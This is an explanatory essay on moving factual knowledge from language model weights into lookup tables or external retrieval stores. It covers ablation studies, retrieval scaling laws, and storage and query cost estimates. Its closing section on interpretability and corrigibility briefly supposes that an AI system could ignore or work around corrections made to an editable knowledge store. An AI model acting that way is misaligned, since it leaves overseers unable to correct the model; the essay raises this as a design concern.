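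Each experiment so far covers part of this test, and the experiments are hard to compare because "knowledge" can mean several things. It can mean a fact, such as that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, or a procedure, such as how to calculate the slope of a line. It can also mean the background knowledge needed to judge a source. For example, knowing that a club's own records are better evidence than a fan's recollection helps when choosing between two web pages that name different bands.

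### Switching off a lookup table

A learned lookup table is convenient for this kind of test because researchers can switch it off. Cheng and colleagues took a model trained with Engram, blocked the table's output and left the rest of the network unchanged. The model kept 29 to 44% of its score on tests of factual recall, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage given with the question.

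Cheng and colleagues concentrated on those two groups, but their chart also covers other abilities. Kellogg converted its figures into losses:

| What the test measures | Loss with the table off |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 56 to 71% |
| Algorithmic reasoning, including mathematics | 33 to 64% |
| Programming | 24 to 42% |
| Reasoning that draws on knowledge | 22 to 28% |
| Common sense | 15 to 19% |
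| Understanding a supplied passage | 7 to 19% |

The losses on algorithmic reasoning count against a clean separation. They were 33% on BBH, 38% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 56% on MGSM and 64% on MATH. MGSM consists of GSM8K problems translated into ten languages, so its larger loss probably has more to do with language than with reasoning. Kellogg suggests that the table may also hold some procedural knowledge, such as when to use a formula. The test can't confirm this because it switched off the whole table at once.

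Switching a table off is also different from training without one. During training, the network received the table's vectors at every token, so it never had to learn to do what the table does. Without those vectors, the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. Cheng and colleagues warn that this adds noise to tests that mix several abilities, so they concentrated on the two extremes.

The paper's other models help show how much this matters. The "switched off" column below is estimated by multiplying the 27-billion-parameter Engram model's score by the share retained. This assumes the test used the final version of that model, which the paper doesn't specify.

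| Test (score, %) | With table, 27 billion | Table switched off (estimate) | Trained without table, 27 billion | Trained without table or experts, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 (reading) | 63.6 | 59 | 60.1 | 57.7 |
| TriviaQA | 50.7 | 15 | 48.8 | 33.0 |
| BBH | 55.9 | 37 | 50.9 | 42.8 |
| GSM8K | 60.6 | 38 | 58.4 | 35.5 |
| MATH | 30.7 | 11 | 28.3 | 15.2 |

With its table off, the large model would do worse on MATH and BBH than a model with 4 billion parameters, although it still has about 21 billion of its own. A shortage of parameters can't explain that, but the large model had learned to rely on its table, while the small one had learned to work without one. Most of the loss in mathematics therefore probably comes from removing something the model relied on, which makes it poor evidence that mathematics needs stored facts.

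The model trained without a table stored nearly as many facts in its extra experts, so the comparison with it also doesn't show how well a network would reason if it had never stored the facts.

Switching off a model's memory after training can be a misleading test of what the memory contributes, as an experiment with image generators shows. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) used FID, a measure of image quality on which lower is better. Closing the gate after training raised FID to 115. But a new model trained with fixed random numbers in the table reached 2.53, compared with 2.43 for a model with a learned table. The table's contents hardly mattered in that case, even though the trained model couldn't work without the table.

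Training can also leave a table almost unused. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 language models, describes two models with tables like Engram's whose gates closed almost completely. The tables changed the models' internal states by less than 0.85% at every point where they fed in, so removing them barely affected performance. The report suggests this happened because earlier layers were already combining neighbouring tokens and because the tables were so small that common and rare phrases shared rows. These models must have kept their facts in the main network, so adding a separate place for facts doesn't guarantee that training will put them there.

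### Supplying the facts during training

A better test would supply the facts from the start of training, so that the model has less need to store them. *More Room for Language* (Samuel, Charpentier and Wold, 2024) did this by training small models to fill in missing words in Wikipedia passages. Some of the models could also read a paraphrase of the complete passage, which stood in for a perfect search result. The paraphrase contained the content but rarely the exact wording, so the model still had to learn how English works.

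The researchers then tested the models without the paraphrases. Because abruptly removing the connection to the paraphrases could disrupt the models, they replaced it with a simple layer and briefly trained only that layer.

The largest models had 98 million parameters. On a test of facts from Wikipedia, the ordinary model scored 53.6 and the one trained with paraphrases scored 41.5, on a scale where 100 means always ranking the right word first. On a second set of facts, the score fell by about half, from 32.1 to 15.8. Grammar scores improved slightly. For example, the score for recovering the grammatical links between words from the model's internal state rose from 78.1 to 80.2. These results support the idea that a model with access to facts stores fewer of them and has more room for other things.

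However, the models trained with paraphrases were worse at following long passages. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests this, fell from 46.0% to 37.5%. One explanation Samuel and colleagues offer is that facts can help a reader resolve an ambiguous passage. Another is that a model with a reliable paraphrase has little reason to learn to connect distant parts of the text. When they replaced half the paraphrases with irrelevant text, LAMBADA accuracy recovered to 43.2%, but the model also stored more facts.

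The second explanation may apply mainly to this experiment. A paraphrase of the passage the model is reading answers almost any question about it, while a real search returns other documents that the model has to connect to the passage. So the experiment is good evidence that supplying facts reduces memorisation, but weaker evidence that it harms comprehension. The models were also tiny by current standards, and they filled in gaps in text instead of writing it.

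### How models learn procedures

If models reasoned by recalling worked answers, removing memorised text would remove reasoning too. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) investigated this by searching a sample of 5 million documents from two models' pretraining data for those behind the models' answers. The models, both from Cohere, had 7 and 35 billion parameters, and each answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions.

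Retraining a model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect of each document $x$ with an influence function:

$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

Here $L(x)$ is the model's prediction error on the document, so training on the document pushes the weights in the direction $-\nabla L(x)$. $H$ measures the curvature of the overall training error, or how sharply the error rises as the weights move in each direction. Its inverse accounts for some weight changes being much easier to make than others. The term $\nabla f$ measures how changes to the weights affect the log-probability of the model's answer. A positive score means that the document made the answer more likely.

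The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the mathematics questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although the answers to many of the individual steps were somewhere in the sample.

Documents that influenced one slope calculation also tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. Many of the influential documents for slopes showed how to calculate one, with a formula or a short program. Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one.

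This suggests a developer could leave out many facts and keep the documents that teach methods. But the sample covered only a small part of the training data, so it may have missed rarer documents that mattered more. The questions were also simple, and Ruis and colleagues didn't test whether the same documents help with different kinds of reasoning.

Some training data contains no facts about the world. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) first trained models on sequences generated by simple algorithms. This improved their performance on later algorithmic tasks, but each type of data improved particular skills. The results are encouraging for building a reasoning core with few facts, though these skills fall well short of general reasoning.

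### Removing memorised text from the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to find the part of a trained model that holds memorised text. They used the same kind of curvature estimate as Ruis and colleagues. They expected that a weight pattern used by many different inputs should matter on average across a large body of text, while a pattern used to recite one passage should matter only for that passage.

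They split each weight matrix $W$ into simple components and gave each one an importance score:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i\, \mu_j$$

Each $v_j$ is a pattern in the numbers entering the layer, and $\mu_j$ measures how strongly it appears on average. Each $u_i$ is a pattern in the numbers leaving the layer, and $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the prediction error is to it. $C_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between the two patterns. In three layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers kept the highest-scoring components, whose scores added up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

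Compared with the original, the edited model kept these shares of its scores:

- 3 to 16% on reciting memorised passages
- 66 to 74% on mathematics that involves a lot of arithmetic
- 74 to 86% on factual questions without a source
- 93 to 99% on factual questions with a source supplied
- 95 to 106% on logical reasoning

The results with and without a source come close to the direct test described at the start. The edited model lost some of its facts but could still use them when a source provided them, and it could still reason logically.

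But the edit mainly removed recitation, since the model kept at least 74% of its factual recall. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. If rare facts depend on weights with few other uses, and common facts on weights with many, rare facts should be the easiest to remove without side effects. The case for external storage is also strongest for rare facts.

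The damage to arithmetic was surprisingly specific. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly worked out 80 and 160 and wrote down 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

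Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its sums or had a precise mechanism for addition that few other tasks use. If it had such a mechanism, the edit removed a skill rather than a memory, so rarely used weights are an imperfect guide to where facts are stored. They also warn that memorised text may return after further training.

### Small models with search

The software engineer Sean Goedecke discusses the idea of a small reasoning core in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* He points out that answering a question about one's inbox shouldn't require computing with the weights that store the order of the kings of England. When a model needs such facts, using a short summary from a search would take much less compute. Small models have also improved enormously, partly because developers can train them on a larger model's full set of probabilities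 for each next token, which carries much more information than the token alone.

Goedecke nevertheless doubts that the most useful models will be "super-reasoners with almost no general knowledge". People learn a technique from concrete examples and generalise it later, so a model that lost the examples might lose the technique too. Good reasoning might also need broad concepts that only large models have room for. Goedecke cites Anthropic's finding that a question about dogs activates only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger model also has patterns for "animal" and "pet".

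A result from June 2026 seems to weaken the second doubt, at least for mathematics and programming. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. It scored 76.4% on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, compared with 78.3% for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. It also succeeded in 123 of 128 attempts at programming problems from contests held in April and May 2026, which were too recent for the answers to have been in its original training data.

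On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2%, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 82.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 91.9%. Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning with checkable answers can be compressed into a small core, while broad knowledge needs many parameters. But part of the gap may come from how VibeThinker-3B was trained, since the slightly larger Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.2% on GPQA-Diamond and did worse on mathematics. VibeThinker-3B also started from a model pretrained on ordinary text and code, so although it shows that a small model can reason, it doesn't show that a model can reason without factual knowledge.

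These tests didn't include search. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent on a local copy of 32 million web pages, where it could practise cheaply, then tested it on the live web.

| Test (score, %) | LiteResearcher, 4 billion | Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (multi-step tasks) | 71.3 | 70.9 | 76.4 | 63.5 |
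| Xbench-DeepSearch (web research) | 78.0 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 71.0 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 27.5 | 43.4 | 54.9 | 67.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 22.0 | 32.9 | 35.2 | 40.8 |

The small agent kept up with the larger models on two tests and fell far behind on the other two. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) describes another agent of the same size with a similar pattern, which scored 70.0% on Xbench-DeepSearch and 24.1% on BrowseComp. The larger models in the table date from 2025, so the gap to the best current systems is probably wider.

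It is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to searching. *LiveBrowseComp* found that BrowseComp rewards models that already know the answers. It also found that search added only 6 to 9 points to the scores of three large models on Humanity's Last Exam, so that test mostly measures what a model can do by itself. The paper's own questions about recent events would make a fairer comparison, because memory barely helps with them.

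*Delegate or Pay* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, using an agent that answers questions by following links through a database of facts. One model directs the search and another reads what it finds. Four billion parameters were enough for the reader. Compared with the standard search model, one with 2 billion parameters lowered the system's performance by 18.7 percentage points and one with 9 billion lowered it by 4.1, but models with 27 billion or more came within 1.6 points. Much larger models brought no further gain.

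This fits Biderman's view that the hard part of retrieval is deciding what to look for, but doesn't show whether the smaller models lacked background knowledge or were just worse at planning. LiteResearcher's results suggest that training can make up for some of the difference.

Very small models may even have trouble reading. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave models passages that contained the answer to a question. With the passage, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it couldn't answer alone. Adding the passage also reduced its accuracy to 58.4% on questions it had answered correctly without one.

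Those figures probably exaggerate the problem. Pandey used older models, most of them heavily compressed, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. Accepting longer or partial answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Passages also had to contain only the words of the answer, so some may not have supported that answer. In the KARLA team's tests, even the smallest model improved greatly when its prompt included clearly organised facts, so small models can use outside facts when the format is simple.

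### What can be moved

The evidence is strongest for moving particular facts, especially rare ones, out of a model's weights. Models store fewer such facts when something else supplies them during training, and Merullo's edited model could still use facts from an outside source after losing some of its own. Facts can also stay useful when they move between models. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) reports that a lookup table trained with one model and then frozen improved a second, smaller model trained around it.

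Procedures are harder to move into a store. A model can read the formula for a slope in a stored textbook, but it still has to recognise when the formula applies and carry out the steps. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) distinguishes between having the relevant facts, recognising which ones a question needs, and applying them correctly, and finds that models also fail at the last two. Mistral-Small-24B, for instance, was relatively good at listing the relevant facts but answered only 19.9% of the reasoning questions correctly. Some individual steps can be moved to a tool, since a calculator would have added up the sheep, but the model still has to choose the steps.

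There is little evidence that the background knowledge needed to judge a source can be moved from the weights to an external store. Even large models judged evidence poorly in the *LiveBrowseComp* tests. A store could include advice on which sources to trust, such as a note that a club's records are more reliable than a fan's recollection. But the model would have to identify when it needed the advice, find it and assess whether it was reliable, so at least some of this knowledge has to be in the weights.

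## What external memory costs and when it pays

Even if developers can move most facts out of a model's weights, they will do it only where it saves money or improves answers. The designs differ in when developers pay for computing. Putting a fact in the weights takes a lot of computing during training, but recalling it takes almost no extra. Storing the fact as text takes little computing, but the model has to read the text again for every question that needs it.

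| Cost | Facts in the main network | Facts in a lookup table | Text in an external store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Many passes over each fact | Many passes over each fact | None for the facts themselves |
| Storage | Accelerator memory (the fast memory built into a GPU) | Ordinary memory or disk | Disk for the text, often ordinary memory for the index |
| Building an index | None | None | One pass over the text with an embedding model |
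| Each query | A little more arithmetic per token | A few rows per token | Often thousands of extra tokens to read |
| Delay | Almost none | Almost none | A search plus the extra reading, in every round |
| Content that others own | Needed at training | Needed at training | Needed for as long as the system uses it |

A standard approximation is that a model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ arithmetic operations to read a token and $6N$ to train on one, because training also requires computing how to change each weight. Indexing a token with an embedding model of $N_e$ parameters therefore takes about $2N_e$ operations, or $N_e/(3N)$ times as many as training the $N$-parameter model on it.

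Indexing can take much less computing than training the language model, or much more. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, used an embedding model with 177 million parameters. Indexing a token with it takes under 1% of the computing needed to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on that token. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, chose an embedding model with 8 billion parameters because it found relevant text more reliably. Indexing their largest store took about a quarter as much computing as training their 3-billion-parameter model, and indexing the store for their smallest model took 12 times as much as training that model.

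### What a store is worth in training

Shao and colleagues built a store of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers and code, and gave models the three best passages for each question. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 improved from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA and from 26.6% to 34.6% on Natural Questions. Even with a store of less than 100 billion tokens, it beat the 13-billion-parameter version without retrieval on both tests. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, rose less, from 45.8% to 49.3%.

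The study found no size at which a larger store stopped helping. But it plotted the results against the logarithm of the store's size, where a rising line can still mean that each improvement needs many times more text than the last. A single copy of Wikipedia, around 1% of the store, was enough to reach 72.6% on TriviaQA and to match the full store's 34.6% on Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia.

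For the same amount of training compute, including indexing, models with a store scored higher than models without one, so retrieval reduces the training compute needed to reach a given score. Shao and colleagues left the compute needed to answer queries to later work, so their results don't show whether the system also takes less compute to run.

A store can also help with text the model has already trained on. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained models with five different amounts of compute and let each retrieve from the same datasets, about 1.2 trillion tokens in total. They estimated how much more training a model without retrieval would need to get the same MMLU score.

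| Training compute (operations) | MMLU alone (%) | MMLU with retrieval (%) | Extra training needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10²¹ | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 times |
| 1.9 × 10²² | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 times |
| 7.0 × 10²² | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 times |
| 1.7 × 10²³ | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 times |
| 7.3 × 10²³ | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 times |

Fang and colleagues conclude that retrieval becomes less effective with scale. Their scores also support a more favourable reading, because retrieval removed about 23% of the model's errors at all five scales. The table's last figure is also the least certain, because matching that score would take more computing than they used for any of their models.

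About 14% of the MMLU questions appeared somewhere in the datasets, but the gains were nearly as large after the researchers removed passages that overlapped with the questions, so the results weren't just due to the store containing the test. Retrieval helped as much as about six times the training, on average, in science and mathematics subjects, compared with two and a half times in the humanities. One might expect the opposite if the store only supplied missing facts. Fang and colleagues suggest that technical material may be harder to absorb in training, and that the extra text may give the model more room to process the question.

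Retrieval raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters from 1.5% to 74.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts.

### A scaling law with a store in it

Singh and colleagues trained their own models at six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. Shao's team had worked mostly with existing models, and Fang's team hadn't varied model size and training separately. For each model, Singh's team varied the size of the store, up to 20 billion tokens, and whether it held new text or text the model had trained on. The system retrieved five passages of up to 900 tokens for each question, and the tests covered reasoning, science and trivia.

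They summarised the results in a formula for the model's perplexity on the correct answer, where lower is better:

$$L(N,D,R) = A\left(\tfrac{N}{10^9}\right)^{-\alpha} + B\left(\tfrac{D}{10^9}\right)^{-\beta} + L_0 \;-\; C\left(\tfrac{N}{10^9}\right)^{-\delta}\left(\tfrac{D/N}{10}\right)^{-\zeta}\log\left(1+\eta\,\tfrac{R}{10^9}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $R$ the number of tokens in the store. The first three terms describe a model without a store:

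- The term with $A$ shrinks as the model gets larger, at a rate set by $\alpha$.
- The term with $B$ shrinks as training gets longer, at a rate set by $\beta$.
- $L_0$ is the perplexity that would remain however large the model and however long the training.

The rest is the reduction due to retrieval:

- $C$ sets its overall size.
- $\delta$ sets how it changes with model size. If $\delta$ is positive, larger models gain less.
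- $\zeta$ sets how it changes with the number of training tokens per parameter. If $\zeta$ is positive, more heavily trained models gain less.
- The logarithm describes how the gain grows with the store, and $\eta$ sets how small a store can be and still help.

For Natural Questions, $\delta$ is 0.604 and $\zeta$ is 0.258. A model with a tenth of the parameters but the same training per parameter therefore gains about four times ($10^{0.604}$) as much from the same store. A model with ten times the training per parameter gains only about 55% ($10^{-0.258}$) as much. Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine tests.

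The formula had an average error of 6.3% on results that Singh and colleagues had held out. A simpler version, in which every model gains the same amount from a given store, had an error of 7.0%, so the evidence that the gain depends on the model is consistent but modest.

Small stores gave most of the gain. At the median, a store with one token per model parameter gave 91% of the largest improvement the team observed. For a model with a billion parameters, that is a billion tokens, or roughly a million passages. Stores up to 20 times larger added little more.

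The 91% figure measures perplexity. The passages were often on the right subject without containing the answer, and such passages can still make the correct answer more likely. But the share of answers that were exactly right on SimpleQA and Natural Questions hardly changed, whatever the model or store. A developer therefore can't use this figure to decide how large a store has to be to answer obscure questions, because answering them depends on whether the store contains the fact at all.

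Singh and colleagues then compared stores of new text with stores made only of training data, for models with 728 million parameters or more. Retrieving from the training data gave 72 to 92% of the gain from retrieving new text, and the difference almost disappeared in the most heavily trained models. Like Fang's results, this suggests that retrieval mostly helps a model use material it has seen but can't readily recall. But the new text was a different sample of the same web collection. The advantage of new text should be much larger for a company's private files or this week's news, which would contain facts that the training data didn't.

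The team also calculated how many training tokens each stored token could replace. On Natural Questions, a stored token replaced 0.23 training tokens in models trained on about one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten tokens per parameter and 13.6 at a hundred. Across the tests, a stored token began to replace more than one training token at about five training tokens per parameter. Retrieval looks better in heavily trained models partly because further training improves them so little, and the total improvement available may still be small.

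### Likelihood and accuracy

Singh and colleagues found that larger and more heavily trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval on all six multiple-choice tests they could analyse this way, although on most of the same tests retrieval had improved perplexity more for the smaller models.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model is choosing between Oasis and Blur, and each name is one token. Perplexity is then one divided by the probability the model gives the correct name.

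| Model | Oasis, before and after retrieval | Blur, before and after | Perplexity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.001 → 0.010 | 0.010 → 0.030 | 1,000 → 100 | Blur → Blur |
| Large | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 5 → 2.5 | Blur → Oasis |

The passage's topic, British bands, makes both names more likely under the small model. Its perplexity falls tenfold, but it still gives the wrong answer. The large model's perplexity only halves, but it can identify which band the passage supports. Singh and colleagues found that the reversal appears when the measurement compares the correct answer with its competitors. Shao and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia, an older family of weak models, which stayed close to chance on MMLU even with 12 billion parameters and retrieved text.

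Accuracy matters more to someone deciding what to build, so the result is evidence that external memory can't make up for the weaknesses of a very small model, at least on questions that require more than copying out a name.

It is unclear whether the advantage of larger models continues above 3 billion parameters. Fang's least-trained model used about four times as much compute as Singh's largest training run. As training compute increased from there, the gain from retrieval on MMLU shrank steadily from 11.9 percentage points to 5.5. Retrieval may improve accuracy more as models learn to use what they read, then less once they have few errors left to correct. The two teams used different tests and retrievers, so this is only a plausible explanation of their combined results.

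The rule of one stored token per parameter is also untested at larger sizes. Singh's 3-billion-parameter model had at most 75 billion training tokens and a store of fewer than seven tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has more than 180 times as many parameters in its main network, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would need the 552 billion stored tokens the rule implies, far fewer or far more. Singh and colleagues also retrieved once per question in a fixed way, so their results don't cover agents that search repeatedly.

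### Ten million facts, stored three ways

The price of storing facts depends on the kind of memory. Accelerator memory costs chipmakers an average of $1.67 per gigabit, or $13.36 per gigabyte, in 2026 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). Ordinary memory sells in shops for $1,300 to $1,400 for 64 gigabytes, or about $21 per gigabyte (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026, *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*). A 30-terabyte solid-state drive for data centres costs $22,600, or about 75 cents per gigabyte (Tom's Hardware, *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*).

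The figure for accelerator memory is a contract price between large companies, while the figure for ordinary memory is a retail price, and only this difference makes accelerator memory look cheaper here. Accelerator memory comes attached to a GPU, so nobody can buy it separately to add to a server.

Now suppose a company wants an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about ten million facts. The calculation needs some assumptions:

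- Each fact carries 40 bits of information, enough to pick one item out of a trillion. At two bits per parameter and two bytes for each parameter, ten million facts take up 200 million parameters, or 0.4 gigabytes.
- Learning the facts takes 100 passes over a 30-token sentence about each one.
- As text, each fact has its own 900-token passage. With a compressed index like Singh's, the store takes up about 37 gigabytes.
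- The company indexes the text with an 8-billion-parameter embedding model.
- Computing costs $2 per 10¹⁸ operations, roughly what it would cost to rent a fast GPU at $3 an hour.

Training takes 3 × 10¹⁰ tokens at 4.8 × 10¹⁰ operations each, or 1.44 × 10²¹ operations. Reading five passages takes 4,500 tokens at 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations each, or 7.2 × 10¹³ operations per query. Parameters in the main network also add some arithmetic to every token. The table includes this arithmetic for queries of 1,000 tokens, counting the answer.

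| | Main network, accelerator memory | Lookup table, ordinary memory | Text on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | $5 | $8 | $28 |
| Training or indexing | $2,880 | $2,880 | $288 |
| Each million queries | $0.80 | Almost nothing | $148 |

Text on disk is the most expensive to store, because it takes up about 90 times as much space as the parameters. But storage is a trivial part of the total in all three designs. What matters is paying about $2,600 more at the start for trained parameters or $148 for every million queries with text:

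$$\frac{(2{,}880 + 8) - (288 + 28)}{148} \approx 17 \text{ million queries}$$

Text on disk is cheapest up to about 17 million queries, and the lookup table is cheapest beyond that. Accelerator memory is never the cheapest of the three, because by 17 million queries its extra arithmetic has cost more than the $3 it saves on storage. A company with 10,000 queries a day would take nearly five years to reach 17 million, whereas a popular chatbot could get there in a day.

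The crossover depends heavily on the assumptions. If the model needed 1,000 passes to learn the facts, the crossover would be at about 190 million queries. If only one query in ten needed the store, and the system could tell which ones, it would take ten times as many queries to reach the crossover.

The case for storing facts as text is stronger when the facts change. If a tenth of them changed every month, the company would pay at least $288 a month to retrain the model, compared with about $29 to index new passages. Retraining would then be worthwhile only above about 1.7 million queries a month. Houliston and colleagues found that retraining can also damage the model's other abilities. The calculation doesn't include the cost of that damage or of wrong answers.

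Most of the running cost comes from reading long passages, which an external store doesn't have to return. A database lookup like KARLA's might add only 50 tokens to a query. At the same rate, that would cost about $1.60 per million queries, and the store would stop being cheaper only at well over a billion queries. For facts that fit neatly into a database, the store is therefore likely to remain cheaper in all but the busiest services.

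Reading the passages also takes time. The 8-billion-parameter model would need about a fifth of a second to read five passages on one fast GPU. A search agent has to wait for each set of results before it can write the next query, so 20 rounds would take at least four seconds of reading, plus the time for the searches and the model's own reasoning.

### Memory prices

Ten million facts fit on a fraction of one memory chip, but the cost of much larger stores and tables depends heavily on memory prices, which have risen steeply. Burke and colleagues report that 64 gigabytes of ordinary memory cost $240 in September 2025 and more than five times as much a year later. Disk prices have also risen. One 30-terabyte drive now costs $22,600, up from $3,460 a year earlier, according to Dexter (2026), in *SSD на 30 ТБ по цене новой машины*, an article on the Russian site iXBT.

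Demand from AI data centres is the main cause of the rise in memory prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that revenue from memory chips rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage make up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending this year and will make up 68% next year.

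Ordinary memory and data-centre disks have risen in price by similar factors, so ordinary memory still costs about 30 times as much per gigabyte. But using a disk now saves more money. Holding DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 203-gigabyte tables in ordinary memory would have cost about $760 per server at the 2025 price, and would now cost about $4,300. On a data-centre disk, they would take up about $150 worth of space. Huang and Liu could read these tables from disk with little loss of speed, so the shortage gives developers a good reason to do the same.

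A large document store has the same problem with its index. If Singh's figures scale up in proportion, a store of 1.4 trillion tokens would need up to 5.6 terabytes for the text, costing about $4,200 on data-centre drives. The compressed embeddings would need about 210 gigabytes of ordinary memory, costing $4,400. Compression makes the search less exact, but without it the embeddings would need 64 times as much memory, costing about $280,000. Computing the embeddings would cost about $45,000 with Singh's embedding model and about $1,000 with Shao's, at the rate assumed above.

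TrendForce expects the price of ordinary memory to keep rising in 2027, though by no more than 5% a quarter in the second half, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TrendForce also expects the average price of accelerator memory to more than double, to $3.70 per gigabit, Sean reports. That increase would make moving facts out of the main network, into a table or text, even more attractive.

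Consumer drives are a partial exception to the shortage. Roach (2026) found in *The SSD crisis is being defeated* that some cost less than 15 cents per gigabyte by late November. A person running a model at home could therefore store a copy of Wikipedia or a lookup table for a few dollars.

### Paying for search and content

A company that searches its own files pays only for computing and storage. One that searches the web usually also pays a search provider, and that fee can exceed the other costs. When Anthropic added web search to its developer interface in 2025, it charged $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the usual price of the tokens. That is one cent per search, about 70 times the cost of reading five passages in the example. If each query about the ten million facts needed one such search, training the facts into the weights would pay for itself after about 285,000 queries instead of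 17 million. An agent that searched 20 times to answer one question would incur 20 cents in search fees.

A developer could save money by keeping copies of popular pages, if their owners allow it, instead of searching repeatedly for the same stable facts. But copies of news and prices would soon be out of date.

Publishers can also charge for their content or refuse access to it. In 2024 News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, agreed to let OpenAI display its journalism in answers. The *Journal* reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also started testing a system that lets sites charge AI companies for each page they crawl.

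Both designs need access to content, but losing that access harms retrieval more. A model already trained on a newspaper's archive keeps what it learned if the newspaper later blocks crawlers, whereas a search agent immediately loses the archive, except for any copies its developer keeps. Retrieval also makes copying more visible because it puts the original text in the model's input, and Singh and colleagues warn that this can expose copyrighted or personal material more readily than training does. Publishers therefore have more bargaining power over retrieval systems, and their fees could lead developers to store more knowledge in the weights even where retrieval has lower computing costs.

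## Does external knowledge make a system easier to interpret?

Some researchers have hoped that external stores of knowledge would make AI systems easier to understand. When DeepMind announced RETRO in December 2021, Borgeaud and colleagues wrote that it "increases the interpretability of model predictions" and that people could make the model's text safer by intervening in its database.

The evidence was two sample outputs. In one, a model had to continue the digits of pi. The version without retrieval got two digits right, while RETRO retrieved the digits and continued correctly. The source of RETRO's answer is easy to identify here, because a nearly identical model couldn't produce the digits from memory, so RETRO almost certainly copied them. The source is much harder to identify when a model could also have recalled the answer.

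In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* (2022), Drexler argued more broadly that his proposed stores of linked embeddings could be readable. He expected the format to encourage separate entries for separate things. He thought some entries would be close enough to ordinary sentences for a program to translate them, with some loss, and that people could explain others with a diagram or a demonstration. In the worst case he considered plausible, people could tell only that an entry was about, say, stars rather than molecules.

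Drexler also thought such stores would help with corrigibility, which means that a system doesn't resist correction by people. If each concept or rule had its own entry, people could revise an entry much as they would edit a list of statements. Several AI systems could share a store, so one correction would be available to all of them. An editable store makes corrections easier to carry out, but a system could still ignore the new entry or work around it.

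One of Drexler's footnotes raises a further difficulty. Developers could train a store's contents into a network for everyday use, so the system could rely on the store without constantly consulting it. The network would then contain a second copy that people couldn't read, and a correction to the store wouldn't reach that copy until the developers retrained the network.

### Where the opaque parts would go

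The reader who doubted that designers could control where knowledge ends up was mainly worried about interpretability. This reader thought an unconstrained network would probably represent the world in complicated ways that don't fit a tidy graph. The reader inferred that if designers forced the network to use such a graph and it stayed just as capable, the complicated processing must still be happening elsewhere. Preventing this would get harder as training methods became more powerful. The reader still thought a readable store could give a rough picture of what a system knows, but not detailed guarantees.

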